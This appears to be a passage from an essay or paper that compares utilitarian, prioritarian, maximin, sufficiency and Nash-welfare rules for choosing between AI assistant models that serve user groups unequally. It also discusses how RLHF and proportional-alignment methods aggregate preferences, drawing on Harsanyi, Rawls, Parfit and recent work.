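*Utilitarians* choose the outcome with the largest total benefit, whoever receives it. If qᵢ is the quality person i gets, they maximize

Σ qᵢ.

With a fixed number of people, this is the same as maximizing the average. The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, supports this rule with a thought experiment. Someone must choose between two societies without knowing which position they will occupy, so they can't favor their own group. They have the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n members. A rational person would maximize expected utility, which here equals the society's average utility. Someone choosing between the three models in the same way would expect 0.60 from M0, 0.625 from M2 and 0.475 from M4, so they would pick M2.

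On the *priority view*, as Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, defines it, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." A prioritarian maximizes

Σ g(qᵢ),

where g is a function that always rises but rises more slowly the better off a person already is. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, a benefit to B matters more because B's level is low, not because A's is higher. The main argument for the view is that it explains why the worse off should often come first without implying that there is anything good about leveling down.

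The priority is not absolute, and the view doesn't specify how strong it is. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a family with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. In Parfit's figures, moving to the city would leave the healthy child at 20 and the other at 10, while moving to a suburb would leave them at 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total and also scores higher under the mild priority function √q, but the city scores higher under the steeper function −1/q³. Starting from M0, a small gain for B offsets a loss to A about 1.4 times as large under √q and 16 times as large under −1/q³.

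*Maximin* ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person alone:

min qᵢ.

The philosopher John Rawls's *difference principle* permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Rawls argued that nobody deserves the talents or social class they were born with, so people who do well out of shared institutions can accept that their advantages must also help those at the bottom. Those at the bottom would have grounds to complain if they had less so that others could have more. Rawls applied the principle only to a society's basic institutions, and only after those institutions had secured equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

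*Sufficiency* is the view that people should have enough. Harry Frankfurt argued that if everyone had enough, it wouldn't matter morally that some had more than others. One version maximizes the number of people for whom

qᵢ ≥ t,

where t is the level that counts as enough. The view is most convincing when falling short is a catastrophe. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only forty units are available. Equal shares of four would kill everyone, while unequal shares could save eight. Roger Crisp defends a version that gives priority to the worse off below the threshold but not above it. Crisp's argument is that there seems to be no reason to favor the merely rich over the very rich when handing out fine wine, as the priority view requires.

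The table applies the four views to two groups of equal size. Higher scores are better.

| View | Score | M0 | M2 | M4 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Average of q | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.475 | M2, M0, M4 |
| Priority view, mild | Average of √q | 0.763 | 0.789 | 0.689 | M2, M0, M4 |
| Priority view, steep | Average of −1/q³ | −8.79 | −4.46 | −9.49 | M2, M0, M4 |
| Maximin | Lowest q | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | M2, M4, M0 |
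| Sufficiency, t = 0.50 | Share who have enough | 50% | 100% | 50% | M2, then a tie |

With equal-sized groups, every view ranks M2 first, so the choice between M0 and M2 is easy. The views differ on whether M4, in which A loses six times what B gains, is better than M0. Maximin ranks M4 above M0, as does the worst-group loss. The steep priority function ranks M4 below M0, although it initially gives a small gain for B 16 times the weight of an equal loss to A. Each further loss to A counts for more as A's quality falls, so the multiple is only about 1.5 by the time A is at 0.50 and B is at 0.45. A still steeper function, −1/q⁴, would rank M4 above M0.

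For sufficiency, the threshold decides almost everything.

| Threshold | Ranking by number who have enough | Ranking by total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | M2 and M4 tied, then M0 | M2 and M4 tied, then M0 |
| 0.50 | M2, then M0 and M4 tied | M2, M4, M0 |
| 0.60 | M0 and M2 tied, then M4 | M2, M0, M4 |
| 0.75 | M0, then M2 and M4 tied | M2, M0, M4 |

If the threshold is 0.75, maximizing the number of people who reach it favors M0, because A reaches it only in M0 and B doesn't reach it in any of these models. This rule then does nothing for the people furthest below the threshold. Minimizing the total shortfall avoids this. A particular threshold is hard to justify unless quality has a natural cutoff, such as the accuracy below which medical answers do more harm than good.

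In all of these scores, a step of 0.05 counts as the same benefit wherever it falls. Parfit assumes this in his examples, and he warns that the units should not be thought of as resources, which usually bring greater benefits to people who have less. An assistant's accuracy is more like a resource. If going from 40 to 50 percent correct helps a person more than going from 80 to 90, even a utilitarian might use √q to convert accuracy into benefit. The later gain could also help more, because a user may have to check every answer until the assistant is nearly always right. A developer who applies a priority function to raw accuracy may therefore be making a factual assumption about usefulness, a moral judgment about the worse off, or both.

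### Counting groups or counting people

Now suppose that A makes up 90 percent of users, and count each person once.

| View | M0 | M2 | M4 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.760 | 0.685 | 0.495 | M0, M2, M4 |
| Priority view, √q | 0.868 | 0.827 | 0.703 | M0, M2, M4 |
| Priority view, −1/q³ | −3.32 | −3.22 | −8.30 | M2, M0, M4 |
| Maximin | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | M2, M4, M0 |
| Sufficiency, t = 0.50 | 90% | 100% | 90% | M2, then a tie |

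The quality each group receives hasn't changed, but utilitarianism and the mild priority function now reject M2 because nine people in A lose 0.10 for every person in B who gains 0.15. The steep function still narrowly accepts it. M2 stays ahead of M0 until A's share of users reaches 60 percent under utilitarianism, about 65 percent under √q and 91 percent under −1/q³. Maximin would choose M2 even if B were a single person.

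A developer who averages the groups' scores with equal weights gives each person in B nine times the weight of a person in A. This favors small groups, whether or not they are worse off. Suppose instead that the well-served group makes up 10 percent of users, and that a new model raises its score from 0.80 to 0.90 while lowering everyone else's from 0.40 to 0.35. The average of the two groups' scores rises from 0.60 to 0.625, but the average across all users falls from 0.44 to 0.405, and the users who lost were already worse off.

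When groups are weighted equally, the ranking also depends on how the developer divides users into groups. Suppose A consists of English speakers and the developer splits it into British and American English. With three groups, M0 averages 0.667 and M2 averages 0.65, so the ranking reverses even though nobody's answers have changed. Weighting each person equally avoids this problem.

There are still arguments for weighting groups. Rawls stated the difference principle in terms of representative members of social classes, as Hertweck and colleagues point out, although most later philosophers have discussed individuals. A head count of current users can also be unfair to a group that is small because the assistant serves it badly. Counting everyone who might use a good assistant would correct for this. That is a better reason to raise B's weight than B's being a group, and it suggests weighting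 B by its number of potential users.

Harsanyi's thought experiment supports counting each person equally, because the chooser is equally likely to be any individual. Ordinary training on average reward counts prompts instead, so a person who sends a hundred prompts a day has a hundred times the influence of a person who sends one. Developers' choice of how to compute the average is a moral one, and it can matter as much as the choice between utilitarianism and the priority view.

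### Harsanyi's case against maximin

Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational as a rule for individuals and unacceptable as a rule for society. An individual following it judges each option by its worst possible result. Someone in New York with offers of a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job if taking it meant flying, because the plane might crash. Harsanyi objected that maximin makes behavior depend entirely on an unlikely event, no matter how unlikely it is.

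This part of the criticism does not apply to one version of Rawls's position. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and sets out to defend the first without relying on the second. A person can hold that institutions should favor the worst off and still accept the risk of flying to Chicago.

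Harsanyi's other examples are about distribution, so the distinction doesn't rebut them. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another example, society can spend its surplus either on teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent or on training that would bring a severely disabled person a trivial improvement. The difference principle requires the training, no matter how many students lose their education as a result. M4 is a milder case of the same kind.

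Rawls replied that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for a doctor's patients or a university's students. Harsanyi found this reply inept because a health service must also decide whether to prioritize the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, and its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked how many people it would take for the basic principles of morality to change.

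The question about numbers is a little unfair to Rawls, because basic institutions may be special not for how many people they affect but because they shape people's whole lives and are hard to leave. But a country's health system has both features, so the health service example remains a problem. For an assistant, Rawls's restriction matters more than Harsanyi allowed. A commercial assistant with several competitors is hardly a basic institution, so its developer can't assume that the difference principle applies to training objectives. A government that made one assistant the only route to public benefits would have a stronger reason to apply it.

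Rawls also appealed to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. He thought that society treats someone as a means if it denies them a benefit because another person would gain more from it. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource they had no prior claim to isn't using them. If it were, he argued, then sacrificing one person's important need to another's trivial one would treat the first person as a means even more clearly.

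Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men's real disagreement was over what the blind choice should represent, not over decision theory. Rawls left probabilities out of the original position, his version of that choice, to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi used equal probabilities to represent an impersonal point of view. If that is right, showing that one of them made a technical mistake can't settle the dispute, and the case for either view has to come from the examples.

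Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, tries to rebuild the case for the difference principle on a more personal form of reciprocity, based on whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. Otsuka says both Rawls and the utilitarians overlook this. It isn't obvious how such a justification would persuade A's users to accept M4, which leaves them 0.30 worse off than they could have been and B's users only 0.05 better off.

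Harsanyi did think economists could use maximin to approximate utilitarianism, for example when they study income taxes, because it needs less detailed comparisons of people's utilities. A developer with poor measurements might use a worst-group objective for the same reason. The approximation is good for M2 with equal groups, where the two rules give similar results, but bad in cases like M4.

### One person's risk and two people's lives

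Most of Harsanyi's examples don't count against the priority view, because it allows a large enough loss to the better off to outweigh a small gain to the worse off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object to the view on different grounds in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012) sets out their two main cases.

In the first case, one person has an even chance of developing a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable to sit up for much of the time, or a slight one, which would limit how far she can walk. Before she knows which she will have, she must choose between a treatment that would make the very severe impairment somewhat less severe and one that would cure the slight impairment. She is indifferent between them because they offer the same expected benefit. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger deciding for her could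 reasonably be indifferent too. The priority view requires the stranger to choose the treatment for the very severe impairment, and would sometimes require this even if the other treatment offered a greater expected benefit.

In the second case, half of a group of people will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one. Here Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree with prioritarians that the severely impaired should come first, but they object that the priority view treats the two cases alike. One person who faces both possibilities might reasonably accept a risk of losing for a chance of gaining, whereas if the possibilities belong to different people, the loser gets nothing in return. In *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012), Otsuka divides this objection into two complaints, that the priority view leaves out justifications that appeal to a person's own interests and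 that it leaves out the competing claims of different people.

Porter replies that choosing to treat the very severe impairment isn't counterintuitive, even when only one person is involved. The treatment would save her from the worse of two possible lives, which might matter more simply because that life would be so bad. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite surveys to support their judgment about the group, but Porter finds no comparable evidence about what a stranger should do for one person. A prioritarian can therefore deny that anything changes between the one-person case and the group case. So the argument isn't decisive, though Porter's reply won't persuade anyone who shares the original intuition.

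Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, defends the view with a case involving two people, Tom and Ted. One is very badly off and the other very well off, but nobody knows which is which. One act would leave the worse-off person at 20 and the better-off person at 80, and another would leave them at 10 and 91. The second act gives each of them a higher expected level, 50.5 instead of 50. Parfit would still choose the first, because the second is certain to leave the worse-off person at 10 instead of 20.

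That reply works well for two people, since someone is sure to be badly off. It is weaker for one person, because she may turn out to have only the slight impairment. Nobody would then be badly off, and giving priority to the worse outcome would have left her worse off than she could have been.

For an assistant, this distinction separates groups from domains. Compare M0 with a new model that scores 0.70 for A and 0.49 for B. The average falls from 0.60 to 0.595, but the average of √q rises from 0.763 to 0.768, so a prioritarian prefers the new model. If A and B are groups with different members, Otsuka and Voorhoeve could agree that B's claim deserves extra weight. If A and B are mathematics and law, and each user is equally likely to need help with either, the new model lowers every user's expected quality, so on their view the developer has good reason to keep M0.

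### Proposals for combining preferences

Several proposed rules for combining many people's preferences into one assistant correspond to these views. MaxMin-RLHF, described earlier, is maximin applied to groups. The utilitarian proposals start from a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. If a social preference satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and treats two prospects as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them, it must be representable as a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses this theorem to justify maximizing Σ wₙUₙ, where Uₙ is person n's welfare and wₙ is that person's weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it leaves open whether to count people or groups. A prioritarian would also reject its premises, because a priority function can rank two prospects differently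 even if they give each person the same expected utility.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that ordinary RLHF doesn't maximize average utility either. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer answer X to answer Y by 1 unit of utility, and 30 percent prefer Y by 10 units. Average utility is 2.3 units higher with Y. But the 70 percent are nearly indifferent and choose X only 73 percent of the time, while the 30 percent almost always choose Y. Overall, users choose X about 51 percent of the time, so the reward model scores X higher. A choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much, so people with strong preferences lose influence.

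Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the model only to which answer wins each comparison more often, not how often it wins. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. On simulated users modeled on real people, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. It wouldn't help in the example above, where the spread is lopsided and X still wins most comparisons.

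*Nash welfare* multiplies utilities instead of adding them:

q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ.

Multiplying the groups' scores gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so it is a form of the priority view. With two groups of equal size, M0 scores 0.32, M2 scores 0.385 and M4 scores 0.225. If each group is weighted by its size, M2 ranks above M0 as long as A makes up less than about 70 percent of users. Multiplication is useful when the scale of a group's utility can't be determined from preference data, because doubling all of B's scores doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

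Adding a constant to B's scores can still change the ranking. John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of people's gains over what each would get without an agreement. Choosing that baseline is another moral decision. If the baseline is 0.39 for both groups, the products are 0.0041 for M0 and 0.0066 for M4, so M4 now ranks above M0 on Nash welfare. If the baseline is what each group gets from M0, A's gain under M2 is negative, which rules M2 out.

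*Population-proportional alignment* divides influence in proportion to numbers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, begin with two answers that divide people almost evenly. If slightly more than half prefer the first, RLHF without a KL penalty gives that answer every time, and a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the result completely. So does Nash learning from human feedback, a game-theoretic method that has nothing to do with Nash welfare except the name. Kim and colleagues require instead that, for every group k of people who share a favorite answer,

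π(yₖ) ≥ α · wₖ,

where π(yₖ) is the probability that the assistant gives that answer, wₖ is the group's share of the population, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that can depend on the pattern of preferences. They also limit how much probability a group can win for its favorite by misreporting its preferences. The limit rises with the group's size and reaches certainty only if the group is the whole population.

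Choosing a random person and giving that person's favorite answer would meet the requirement exactly, with α = 1. But pairwise comparisons don't always show how many people favor each answer. If half the population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y, even though half the people now favor Y and nobody favors X. Kim and colleagues' method therefore works out which population shares are consistent with the data and chooses a policy close to them. A developer who knows each person's preferences has more options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that, under its assumptions, a single model can match the average effect of following a random person, and that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this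 rule.

To see how proportionality relates to the moral views, suppose 90 percent of people want one answer to a prompt and 10 percent want another. Each person gets 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other, and the assistant can't tell who is asking. The table shows how often it should give the majority's answer if each person counts once.

| Rule | Majority's answer |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 100% |
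| Priority view, √q | 99% |
| Nash welfare | 90% |
| Exact proportionality | 90% |
| Priority view, −1/q³ | 63% |
| Maximin | 50% |

Proportionality and Nash welfare give the same result here, so in conflicts like this one proportionality gives moderate priority to the worse off. If the developer weighted the two groups equally, the best mixture would be 50 percent under both priority functions, Nash welfare, and maximin, while utilitarianism would rank every mixture equally.

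The agreement ends when a compromise is possible. Kim and colleagues note that their requirement considers only each group's favorite answer. Suppose the population is split evenly between two answers, and a third answer is worth 0.9 to everyone. Choosing a random person's favorite would give each person 0.5 on average and would never produce the third answer, which is nobody's favorite. Always giving the third answer would raise everyone to 0.9. An α below 1 allows this answer some of the time, but any share guaranteed to the favorites limits how often.
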